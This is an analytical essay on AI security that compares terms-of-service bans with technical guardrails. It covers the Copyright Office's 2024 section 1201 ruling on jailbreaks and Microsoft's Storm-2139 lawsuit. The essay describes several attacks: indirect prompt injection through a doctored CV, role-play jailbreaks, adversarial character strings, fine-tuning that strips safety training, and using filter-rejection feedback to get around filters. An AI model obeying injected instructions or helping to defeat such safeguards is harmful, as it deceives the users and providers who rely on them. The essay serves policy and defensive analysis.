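# Contractual prohibition and technical prevention as the basis for AI security guarantees

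## What a prohibition and a technical barrier each promise

Companies that run AI models use contracts and engineering to keep people from misusing them. Every user accepts the provider's terms of service, which list forbidden uses or refer to an acceptable-use policy that does. Providers also use guardrails, which are technical measures, such as safety training or filters, meant to stop a model from producing forbidden output. The contract also forbids getting around the guardrails, so a user who gets a chatbot to produce forbidden output both breaks the contract and defeats the guardrails. A provider that calls its product secure may mean that the contract prohibits misuse or that the guardrails prevent it.

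Contractual prohibitions and technical guardrails address many of the same risks. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), many developers describe safety training as a way to make a model less likely to produce outputs that break their policies. For instance, the risks that Meta tried to train out of its Llama 2 model correspond closely to the policy in that model's licence. Prohibitions and guardrails differ in whom they apply to and in what happens when they fail, and both differences stem from the way a model takes in its instructions.

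### One stream of text

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The sequence has to contain everything relevant to a task, including the provider's standing instructions, the app developer's instructions, the user's request, and the text of any web page, email or file the user wants the model to work on. Providers label each part with its source, but the labels are also tokens in the same sequence.

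Programmers have solved a similar problem in older software. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and the database would run them, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database engine cannot treat that text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no such separation to enforce, and writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

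Developers instead train the model to respect a ranking of instructions, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls a chain of command. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which system messages from the provider come first, then the developer's messages, then the user's, and last the output of tools, which includes fetched web pages and search results. The paper also defines the rule formally. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set allowed by the instructions of the i-th role in the ranking. If Cᵢ overlaps with Bᵢ₋₁, the set the higher roles have left open, the model must stay inside the overlap, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If there is no overlap, the model must disregard the lower role's instructions, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. For example, if the provider forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies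 both, so the model must disregard the request.

The rule is exact, but a trained model only approximates it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside the models for the reason. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening and found that style outweighed the label. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the measure for "own reasoning" with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's.

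In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that success rose with the confusion they measured, from 2% of attempts in the least confused group to 70% in the most confused. That alone is a correlation, but they also had another model reword one family of hostile texts, keeping the argument and removing the telltale style. Success fell from 61% to 10%, which is better evidence that the style made the attacks succeed. It seems that a stranger's sentence can pass for the user's because the model processes text that sounds like the user much as it processes text from the user.

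### Who writes the hostile text

Three attacks exploit this weakness, and the simplest way to tell them apart is to ask who wrote the words.

In a **jailbreak**, the user words the input to get something that the guardrails should prevent.

In **prompt extraction**, the user again writes the prompts, but tries to obtain the product's hidden instructions, which a company may regard as a trade secret. Court papers often call this "prompt injection", so readers can confuse it with the next attack.

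In **indirect prompt injection**, a third party puts instructions in content that the model will read for somebody else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it. The attack deceives the recruiter, who is the user and has done nothing wrong.

Google (2023) made these distinctions early, in its bug bounty rules. Injections that a victim cannot see and that change the victim's account were in scope. Extracting a product's initial prompt counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information, and jailbreaks in a user's own session were listed separately.

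### The clauses

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January, forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations we put on our Services", and its *Europe Terms of Use* have nearly the same wording. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", so a well-meaning tester who has not asked first also breaches them.

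Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs use of the Claude models, users may not "intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" in the company's products without prior authorisation. The policy lists "jailbreaking or prompt injection" as examples.

Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 30 July, prohibit "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outside the company's own testing programmes. Its older *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which applies to its AI products, prohibits bypassing "abuse protections or safety filters".

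The April version of the terms for the chatbot Grok, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), named X.AI LLC as the company with which the user contracts. The October version, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), names SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) has the same six words as Google's terms and adds: "Don't circumvent safeguards unless you are part of an official Red Team". (A red team attacks a system, with permission, to find its weak points.) People who use Grok inside the social network X come under X's terms instead. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reported that, from January 2026, X was adding language to protect its AI systems and making users responsible for their prompts and the outputs.

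*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of these four companies and the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found substantial variation overall. The four companies' terms on bypassing safeguards are similar, though. Three of them list prompt injection alongside jailbreaking as something users do. That description fits prompt extraction well enough, but it fits the candidate with the doctored CV poorly, since the candidate may never have opened the recruiter's AI product.

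### Whom the contract reaches

Under the legal doctrine of privity, a contract generally binds only those who are party to it. The law has relaxed this doctrine for benefits, so two parties can agree to give a benefit to an outsider, who can then enforce it in many places. SpaceXSI does this for its corporate affiliates and for Apple, while Google's terms rule out any such rights for outsiders. The law has hardly changed for duties, and two parties still cannot by contract impose one on somebody who never agreed to anything.

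A person can become a party to a provider's terms just by using its service. Google treats anyone who uses its services as having accepted its terms, even if they aren't signed in. Anthropic applies its policy to "anyone who submits inputs", including people who use another company's product built on Claude. Those people may have no dealings with Anthropic, so the ban will usually have to be passed on to them by contract, first from Anthropic to the developer and then from the developer to its customers.

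Writing a hostile document does not make its author part of that chain. The author may well have an account with the same provider, since many people do, and a clause as broad as Google's ban on abusing its services might then apply. But to enforce it, the provider would first have to find out which account holder wrote the document.

The person who uploaded the file is much easier to find, and is certainly a party to the contract. OpenAI makes users responsible for their input. SpaceXSI specifies that input includes "files, folders, drives", and makes users responsible for the consequences of any action Grok takes on their behalf, such as sending messages or changing files. Read literally, SpaceXSI's terms would make a recruiter who gave Grok the doctored CV responsible for the CV and for what Grok did after reading it. Anthropic's clause includes the word "intentionally", which would exempt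 the recruiter. The other three companies' corresponding clauses do not include it, although it is hard to see why a provider would pursue a customer whom somebody else had tricked.

Against a user who really has broken the terms, a provider has three usual remedies.

*Suspension* is the quickest remedy because the provider doesn't need a court. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes notices first and restrictions after repeated violations, with a right of appeal. Both companies use automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, and *Building safeguards for Claude* explains how Anthropic does this. Suspension is a weak remedy because a suspended user can open another account. Anthropic forbids this too, but the user can also ignore that prohibition.

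*Damages* are money to compensate for the loss the breach caused. The provider has to prove that loss, and a single jailbreak may cost the provider almost nothing even if the output seriously harms others.

An *injunction* is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a person who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt of court. OpenAI sends most disputes with its users to private arbitration but makes an exception for court injunctions against "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". An injunction is of little use against someone the provider cannot name or find. The provider also needs a court that will enforce the usage terms, whether it seeks damages or an injunction, and this is at issue in xAI's lawsuit against a Grok user.

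Computer-misuse law applies even to people who have signed no contract. It forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or damaging one. The US version, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also covers people who exceed the access they were given, and it allows criminal charges and, in some cases, lawsuits by victims.

Anti-circumvention law forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or supplying tools for doing so. In the United States, this law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Copyright Office considered in 2024 whether a jailbreak counts as such a bypass.

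### Three meanings of "guarantee"

People in AI security use "guarantee" in at least three senses, and much of the disagreement in the field comes from switching between them.

A guarantee can mean **a promise with a remedy**, where somebody pays if the promise fails. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, OpenAI will, with exceptions, cover business customers who use its API against third-party claims that their output infringes the claimant's intellectual property.

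The consumer terms limit what providers promise users about security. OpenAI does not warrant that content will be secure, and it caps its liability at $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. Google's cap works similarly, with a minimum of $200. SpaceXSI writes that it "cannot guarantee" that outsiders will never defeat its security measures, and it caps its liability at $100 or whatever the user has paid. Local law can override these limits, and Google and SpaceXSI exempt gross negligence and wilful misconduct from theirs. The clauses against bypassing safeguards are promises with a remedy, but the user makes them to the provider, and none of these providers promises the user that an attack will fail.

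Technical prevention can also mean **a measured failure rate**. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher- and lower-priority instructions, using a second model to invent new attacks during training. With a safety policy in its system message, the model's rate of unsafe behaviour on their tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. These rates are specific to the tests, and human attackers who adapted to what they saw succeeded more often. The same training raised the share of their attacks that the model withstood from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one in eight still succeeded.

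A new kind of attack can succeed far more often than earlier tests suggested. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on which plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time. An attack built on role confusion succeeded 17% to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 family and more than 80% of the time on the other models. The earlier figures were accurate for the attacks people had thought of by then.

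The strongest meaning of a guarantee is **a property that holds by design**, so nobody has to estimate how often an attack will succeed. With parameterised queries, for example, no input can turn into a command. The telephone network once sent control signals down the same line as the voice, so people could operate it by whistling the right tone. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a new standard in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel, after which whistling did nothing.

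The guarantee from a technical barrier is narrow, and it holds only if engineers build the barrier correctly. When it does hold, an attacker gains nothing by trying again. David C thinks there is a good chance that language models will never have such a guarantee against prompt injection, and advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" the attack. The advice to developers is to put ordinary, predictable software around the model to limit what it can do once someone has deceived it.

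### A hundred attempts at one percent

A failure rate sounds safer than it is when the attacker can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 0.99, and a hundred all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If a guardrail fails on one attempt in a hundred, an attacker's chance of at least one success is about 63% after a hundred attempts and 95% after about 300. If the provider makes the guardrail ten times better, so that only one attempt in a thousand works, the chance after a hundred attempts falls to about 9.5%, but after a thousand it is back to 63%. A better guardrail makes the attacker work longer, which helps a lot when each attempt takes effort and not much when a script makes them. The attempts can also have different targets, so an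 attacker who sends one doctored document to a hundred companies has made a hundred attempts.

Treating attempts as independent is a simplification that can mislead in either direction. If the attacker sends the same text to the same model each time, the attempts may all fail for the same reason, and the hundredth adds little to the chance of success. If the attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed. Ye and colleagues found rates ranging from 2% to 70% depending on how the text registered inside the model, which suggests that an average rate is a poor guide to how often an attacker who knows which texts to choose will succeed.

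The calculation also assumes that nobody interrupts the attacker, and here a prohibition can measurably help. Suppose the provider notices one failed attempt in twenty and immediately closes the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, however many attempts the attacker planned. The guardrail is no stronger, but the provider has used its right to suspend accounts to limit the number of attempts. This doesn't help if the attacker can freely open new accounts or attacks through other people's accounts.

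### When a penalty deters

Even without catching everybody, a prohibition may put people off trying. On the usual economic model, a rational attacker holds back only if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker, F is the cost of the punishment to the attacker, and G is the gain. A guardrail enters the same inequality from the other side. If the attack might fail, the attacker has to discount the gain by the chance of success, and a smaller penalty is then enough.

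In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer pays for an account and has built a small business on it. The forbidden output is worth $300 to the developer, losing the account would cost $2,000, and the chance of detection is 30%. The expected penalty is $600, which is more than the output is worth, so the developer does not try to obtain it. The provider has the developer's payment details and a log of every prompt, and it can impose the penalty by itself.

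An attacker who writes a document anonymously might stand to gain the same $300. Suspension would not deter this attacker, who has no account at stake, and there can be no damages for breach without a contract. Any penalty would have to come from computer-misuse law or some other general law, after somebody has traced the file. If the chance of being penalized is one in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed $300,000 to outweigh the gain.

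The four companies' terms do not give a value for p, and not all real attackers calculate carefully. Some jailbreak for amusement, and some people obey rules that nobody enforces. But the gap between the two cases does not depend much on the figures. Providers can raise F for the people bound by their terms by adding a line to those terms. For whoever wrote the document, p is close to zero and the contractual part of F is zero, and rewording the clause changes neither.

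## The Copyright Office's 2024 decision on jailbreak prompts

A statute can bind people who never agreed to a provider's terms. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American anti-circumvention law, would suit AI companies particularly well. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and section 1203 lets a court award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of financial loss. A claim for breach of contract requires that proof. If jailbreaks counted as circumvention, a user who succeeded a thousand times could owe up to $2.5 million.

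In October 2024 the US Copyright Office concluded that jailbreak prompts probably don't count as circumvention under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The question arose indirectly, when researchers who test AI systems asked for an exemption because they were worried about section 1201. The head of the Office, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing it because the researchers did not seem to need one.

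### The test in section 1201

The Register's reasons in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) depend on two definitions in the statute. There must be a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and someone must circumvent it.

A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. To circumvent the measure means to descramble or decrypt the work, "or otherwise to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the owner's authority.

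The definition of "effectively" requires a measure to have something like a key. It sets no standard for how hard the measure must be to defeat, although the word suggests one. A website that asks for a password fits the definition because visitors have to supply information to get in.

Some people have lawful reasons to get past a lock, so every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Register's recommendation. Petitioners must show that lawful uses of some class of works are suffering, or are likely to suffer within three years, and that the ban is the cause. The AI researchers failed to show that the ban was the cause.

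### The petition

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models in order to study bias. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, backed the petition, as did the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics. They wanted the permission to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including work on discrimination, copyright infringement and sexual imagery. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but they doubted that it would protect someone who prompted a model to produce racially discriminatory output. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that they repeated the argument to the Office that August.

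The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of such research. The opponents included a coalition of copyright owners and the organisations responsible for the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They argued that terms of service were what stopped the researchers, and that the Office had no power to waive those terms.

The Register largely agreed with the opponents about the cause. She narrowed the request to programs within generative AI systems that companies run as online services, because the evidence concerned products such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. She called the research valuable and thought it was probably fair use. But she found that the researchers' methods probably fell outside section 1201, so an exemption would not help them. The Library of Congress issued the final rule on 28 October 2024, without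 the exemption.

### Accounts and rate limits

A login is the standard example of an access control, and the Register accepted that hacking one could violate section 1201. But the researchers described responding to company bans by opening a new account with a different credit card and phone number, or by borrowing a colleague's account. Most federal district courts hold that a person who enters valid credentials has not circumvented an access control, even if that person had no right to use them.

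Opening a new account after a ban therefore breaches the contract but does not violate section 1201. On the Register's reading, the anti-circumvention law does not fix the main weakness of suspension, which is that a banned user can come back.

Rate limits restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. The Register found that they don't control access in the statutory sense, because users comply by holding back requests and don't have to supply anything. The researchers usually responded to the limits by waiting longer after each error message. OpenAI's documentation explains this technique, with sample code, so the Register considered it closer to compliance than to circumvention.

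Some researchers also rotated their IP addresses, which looks more like evasion because it makes requests seem to come from different places. The Register relied on a 2016 ruling about a coupon website that had blocked traffic from certain cloud companies and internet providers. The court found that the block did not effectively control access, because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers. The Register described the evidence on IP rotation as thin.

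### Filters, system prompts and safety training

The Register sorted guardrails into three groups. Filters are separate programs that check a prompt before it reaches the model, or the output before it reaches the user. System prompts are hidden text that the company adds to the user's input to steer the model. Safety training, which she called alignment training, changes the model itself to make objectionable output less likely.

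She rejected all three as access controls because a "near infinite variety of prompts" will pass the filters and produce an answer without the user needing a key. She added that the line between allowed and forbidden prompts is blurred. In tests of Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, the filters blocked 97% to 99% of harmful requests but also 2% to 5% of helpful ones. Another study found that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them. Both sets of figures come from 2023, but her argument that users don't need a key does not depend on them.

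Even if guardrails did control access, she doubted that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent them. In one paper, a chatbot refused a question about malware but answered it when researchers embedded the question in a role-play. The role-play may defeat the guardrail's purpose, but the system processes it like any other prompt, and the user has not removed or disabled anything. This fits how language models work, since the jailbreak and the company's instructions are part of one sequence of tokens.

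Two techniques fit this reasoning less well. The first is adding a string of seemingly random characters to a prompt that the model would otherwise refuse. The Register conceded that this was the closest example in the evidence to traditional circumvention, but doubted that it impaired the safety training any more than clever wording did.

The second is fine-tuning, in which a customer continues a model's training on the customer's own data. This changes the model, and someone can use it to remove safety training. The Register replied that harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens safety training by accident, so the training can hardly be an effective control. That is a good reason to doubt that safety training is an access control, but a weaker reason to excuse someone who removes it on purpose, because "impair" describes that conduct quite well. If safety training did qualify as an access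 control, deliberately removing it through fine-tuning would be much harder to defend than using a role-play prompt.

The Register concluded that the consequences of a jailbreak "arise from the platform's interpretation of its terms of service". On this view, a guardrail makes a product harder to misuse but gives the provider no extra legal claim against people who get past it. The provider can rely only on its contract, unless some other law applies.

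The Register of Copyrights limited her conclusion to the evidence before her, and it does not bind the courts. She also wrote that she was not approving the researchers' conduct. Microsoft has still brought section 1201 claims in its lawsuit against the Storm-2139 group, as has OpenEvidence in its lawsuits over extracted system prompts.

### NTIA's dissent on system prompts

The Register has to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. NTIA supported the exemption. It agreed with the Register that opening new accounts and evading rate limits were outside section 1201, but disagreed about prompts written to extract a system prompt. NTIA argued that a researcher who uses such a prompt circumvents a technological measure if developers have trained the model not to reveal its system prompt.

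NTIA's example has an advantage over most jailbreaks because it involves an identifiable work. Somebody wrote the system prompt before the user arrived, and a long one may well be original enough for copyright. When a user jailbreaks a model to get instructions for a weapon, the text does not exist until the model produces it.

The statute again poses a difficulty for NTIA because it describes a measure that grants access to people who supply the right thing with the owner's permission. If a model is supposed to keep its system prompt from every user, there is nothing a user could supply to gain access. A court could read "a process or a treatment" broadly enough to cover such a model, but the wording doesn't obviously support that reading.

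The Register answered NTIA in one sentence that referred back to her discussion of jailbreak prompts. She did not separately analyse whether a system prompt is a protected work or whether the model's refusal controls access to it. Her recommendation is therefore much stronger authority on ordinary jailbreaks than on prompt extraction.

NTIA also disputed the idea that contracts made section 1201 irrelevant, arguing that a researcher willing to break a user agreement might still fear the statute because its penalty may be higher. This reasoning about deterrence is sound, but the Register objected that nobody had named a research project that this fear had stopped.

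### Later rulings on web scraping

Courts have since applied the same two definitions to companies that collect text from the web. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, IGN and Mashable, alleged that OpenAI's web crawler had ignored its robots.txt files, which list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Judge Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He wrote that a robots.txt file does not control access to a website, just as a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass" does not control access to a lawn, because a crawler can read the page without supplying anything. He also found that OpenAI had not circumvented the file, since ignoring a request does not disable it.

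A clause against jailbreaking in a provider's terms is a sign of this kind. It is less obvious whether a guardrail is one too, and a footnote in the ruling shows why. Ziff Davis had cited a 2007 case in which a robots.txt file counted as an access control. Stein distinguished that case because the file prevented people from viewing old web pages through the Wayback Machine, an internet archive. Such a file can be a barrier or only a request, depending on whether the system that holds the content obeys it.

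A chatbot resembles the archive in this respect. Its system prompt may be only text, but the model usually follows it, so a user who wants a forbidden answer can't simply ignore the instruction and has to write something that stops the model from following it. The ruling therefore supports the Register's general approach, but it leaves room to argue that a jailbreaker does more than disregard a written prohibition.

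*Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026) supports that argument more strongly. SerpApi sells a tool that automatically collects Google's search results, and the AI search company Perplexity allegedly used it to obtain Reddit posts. Google protects its results with SearchGuard, a system that uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to block automated visitors. According to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, a summary of the decision by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the court held that SearchGuard could qualify as an access control even though any human could read the same results. The judge compared it to a facial-recognition system that opens a door for residents and keeps other visitors out.

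The court also accepted that Reddit had plausibly alleged circumvention. Reddit alleged that SerpApi's tool used proxy servers and false browser identification, and mimicked human behaviour. Several of the older cases that the Register cited had treated deception as outside section 1201, at least when the defendant simply used somebody else's password. An AI provider can use the court's reasoning to argue that disguising a jailbreak prompt as a harmless request is also circumvention.

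The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed that Reddit's allegations were true, and Reddit has not yet proved any of them. The decision weakens the Register's point that most prompts get through a chatbot's filter, since most human visitors get through SearchGuard too. But SearchGuard still has something like a key, because a visitor has to pass its tests. A chatbot's filter only looks at what the visitor has asked for, so it lacks a key even under this decision.

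Google had sued SerpApi over the same system. A federal court in California dismissed its section 1201 claims in July 2026, although Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page reported that the judge left Google free to refile. Section 1201 protects measures that copyright owners have authorised, so it was not enough that Google had built the system. Loeb & Loeb explain that Google alleged it held licences to the content in its results but did not give enough detail about their terms. Reddit's claims succeeded; it had described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google and a duty to protect its content from unauthorised access.

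### Would a stronger guardrail pass?

A filter that failed only once in a million attempts would remove the Register's objection that the line between allowed and forbidden prompts was blurred. Her main objection would remain. The filter still would not be an access control, because ordinary users could get in without providing anything.

Changing the design would make more difference than lowering the failure rate. If the provider kept a less restricted model behind a login for approved customers, the login would be the kind of measure the statute describes. Someone who hacked it could be liable, but borrowing an approved customer's password probably would not create liability, at least under the approach most district courts have taken.

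The provider would also have to name the copyrighted work that its guardrail protects. That work could be the model, but no authority has conclusively settled whether models are copyrightable, and people who use a model online may never gain access to the model itself. The software around the model is more likely to be copyrightable, but evading a filter does not give a user its code, and users can reach the interface by logging in normally. The organisations behind the DVD and Blu-ray locks argued against the petition that getting past a guardrail gives a user no additional access to the underlying work.

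Models can also reproduce passages from their training data, and Ziff Davis alleges that OpenAI's models have done this with its articles. A guardrail against such copying would protect copyrighted works, but publishers would own those works. After *Google v. SerpApi*, a provider would have to show that those publishers had authorised it to control access, and a publisher that is suing the provider is unlikely to have done so. This leaves the system prompt as the provider's best candidate.

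When the hostile instruction is in an uploaded document, a different copyrighted work may be at stake. Suppose the document makes an assistant send the user's confidential files to a stranger. The files may be copyrighted, and the user's login protects them. But the stranger has not broken the login, because the assistant already had access with valid credentials. The cases on borrowed passwords suggest that a court might see this as misuse of legitimate access, which would put it outside section 1201, though none of the rulings described here dealt with such an attack. Computer-misuse law seems a more natural basis for a claim.

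### What the prohibition costs honest testers

Some of the petition's supporters welcomed the Register's reasoning even though she had turned them down. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* called the rationale "actually good news", because the Office had clarified that common research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* took a similar view. The Register had also said that an exemption might have implied that everyone outside it was breaking the law, when they probably weren't.

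But the contracts still applied. The petition's supporters had given the Office *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), in which Shayne Longpre and colleagues addressed this problem. They proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and not to suspend their accounts. They thought the second promise was necessary because legal protection alone would not stop a company from locking a researcher out.

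The Register used that last point against the petition. If researchers would lose their accounts whatever the law said, then section 1201 was not what stood in their way. She went through the examples they had offered:

- The researchers behind a study called *Masterkey* ran only limited tests on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because it suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. They tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots without reported trouble.
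- Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who was studying whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those as well and kept the subscription fees.

Neither example involved a threat under section 1201, and the Register found no other case of research that the statute had deterred. Projects that nobody started are hard to document, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence than it may seem. Her argument about causation was still persuasive, because the researchers' own evidence was mostly about account bans.

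That evidence does show that contractual enforcement has a drawback. Longpre and colleagues reported that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's open models, which researchers can download and attack locally without risking a ban. If so, outsiders were testing closed products less, and the public had less independent evidence of how well their guardrails worked. Enforcement also deters the wrong people, since an academic who publishes under a real name has much more to lose than a malicious user with a disposable account.

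The current terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI allow testers to bypass safeguards only with permission from the company being tested. Longpre and colleagues wanted broader protection, for independent research that a company might not welcome.

State legislatures have not filled the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that ten state bills on frontier AI regulate developers but contain no safe harbour for security research done with an AI model's help. Such research differs slightly from testing the model itself, though the same person often does both.

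Section 1201 may pose a greater legal risk to researchers who collect material from the web than to those who jailbreak chatbots, given how the court treated SearchGuard. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Stoltz (2026) says in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that researchers and journalists need new tools to make sense of the mass of material online.

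### The 2027 rulemaking

In 2024 the Register invited the researchers to return with evidence that section 1201 was obstructing them. The next round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the deadline for petitions was 24 August 2026, and the Office has grouped the proposals into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December, opponents' in February 2027 and replies in March. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

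*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) describes six of the ten proposed classes, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. None of the six concerns AI research, though one of the other four might.

Gayed also reports that the Office intends to renew the exemptions for text and data mining and for good-faith security research. The first lets researchers at nonprofit institutions bypass technical locks, within limits, to compile training data for AI models. The second covers only devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired or systems whose owner or operator has agreed to the test, so it is of little use to someone who wants to test a finished model on a company's servers without permission. In 2024, NTIA asked the Register to read the security exemption broadly enough to include some trustworthiness research,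 but she declined, partly because of that condition.

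## Microsoft's lawsuit against the Storm-2139 group

On 19 December 2024, two months after the Register's recommendation, Microsoft sued ten people it could not yet name in a federal court in Virginia, relying partly on section 1201. It accused them of selling access to its AI image generator through other customers' accounts and helping buyers get past the safeguards. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Its members had to get past a login and a set of content filters, and Microsoft's legal case is much stronger on the login than on the filters.

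### The scheme

Microsoft rents OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E, to businesses through the Azure OpenAI Service. By default, a customer's software sends an API key with each request to identify itself. The key is a string of 52 random letters and digits, too long to guess. But anyone who copies a key can use it, and programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish.

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company noticed in late July 2024 that somebody was using customers' keys to make forbidden images. The keys came from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft told the court it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all of them. Its blog post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says the group's members exploited credentials "scraped from public sources".

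Within the group, creators wrote the tools, providers adapted them and sold access, often at several price levels, and users made the images. One program gave users a simple page for typing prompts. A second relayed the prompts to Microsoft with a customer's stolen key attached, so Microsoft's computers treated them as the customer's requests and charged the customer's account. Someone who emailed Microsoft's lawyers after the suit became public said one such relay had more than 3,500 users.

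Microsoft's filters still applied to requests made with a stolen key. Microsoft runs classifiers on the prompt and the output, and by default it rewrites image prompts to make them safer, such as those that mention public figures. The group's software tried to prevent the rewriting and showed users when a filter had rejected a prompt. Microsoft alleges that this feedback helped them find ways past the filters. They made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

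The stolen keys also made suspension much less useful. Microsoft looks for patterns of abuse, emails the customer when it confirms one, and can suspend the account if the abuse continues. Here the customer was a victim of the theft, so suspending the account would have cut off an innocent business while the thief moved on to the next key.

### Seven claims and no breach of contract

Azure customers agree not to "work around any technical limitations" in the product, and Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services prohibits sexually explicit content. The defendants' conduct violated both rules, but none of Microsoft's seven claims was for breach of contract. Most of the claims depend on the stolen keys.

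| Claim | What the defendants allegedly did | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entered Microsoft's computers without authorisation | Stolen keys |
| Section 1201, circumvention | Got past the access controls on Microsoft's software | Mainly stolen keys, partly bypassed filters |
| Section 1201, trafficking | Supplied tools designed for circumvention | Mainly stolen keys, partly bypassed filters |
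| Lanham Act (trademark) | Made or distributed images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source | Microsoft's name in the image data |
| Racketeering (RICO) | Ran a joint enterprise through wire fraud and fraud with access credentials | Stolen keys |
| Trespass to chattels | Used Microsoft's computers without permission | Stolen keys |
| Tortious interference | Drained accounts that customers had paid for | Stolen keys |

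Only the last of the seven claims directly involves contracts, namely Microsoft's contracts with the customers whose keys the group took. None of the claims bases liability on the harm to the people in the images.

Microsoft bases its trademark claim on a safety measure, the label that Azure attaches to each image to show that AI made it. The label's hidden data includes Microsoft's name, and Microsoft argues that the label could make people think the company had approved the images. Microsoft also alleges that the group's software could remove the label, and images without the label would not support the trademark claim.

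The trafficking claim covers people who wrote tools but may never have used Azure. For example, Microsoft alleges that the defendant in Hong Kong adapted the relay program to work with Google's cloud service and what appear to be stolen Google keys. Microsoft named this defendant in the trafficking and racketeering claims but not in the computer-misuse claim.

### If a paying customer had done it

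Three of the defendants, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, used the stolen access but did not seem to have made any images that broke Microsoft's rules. Microsoft still sued them for computer misuse, circumvention, trespass and tortious interference.

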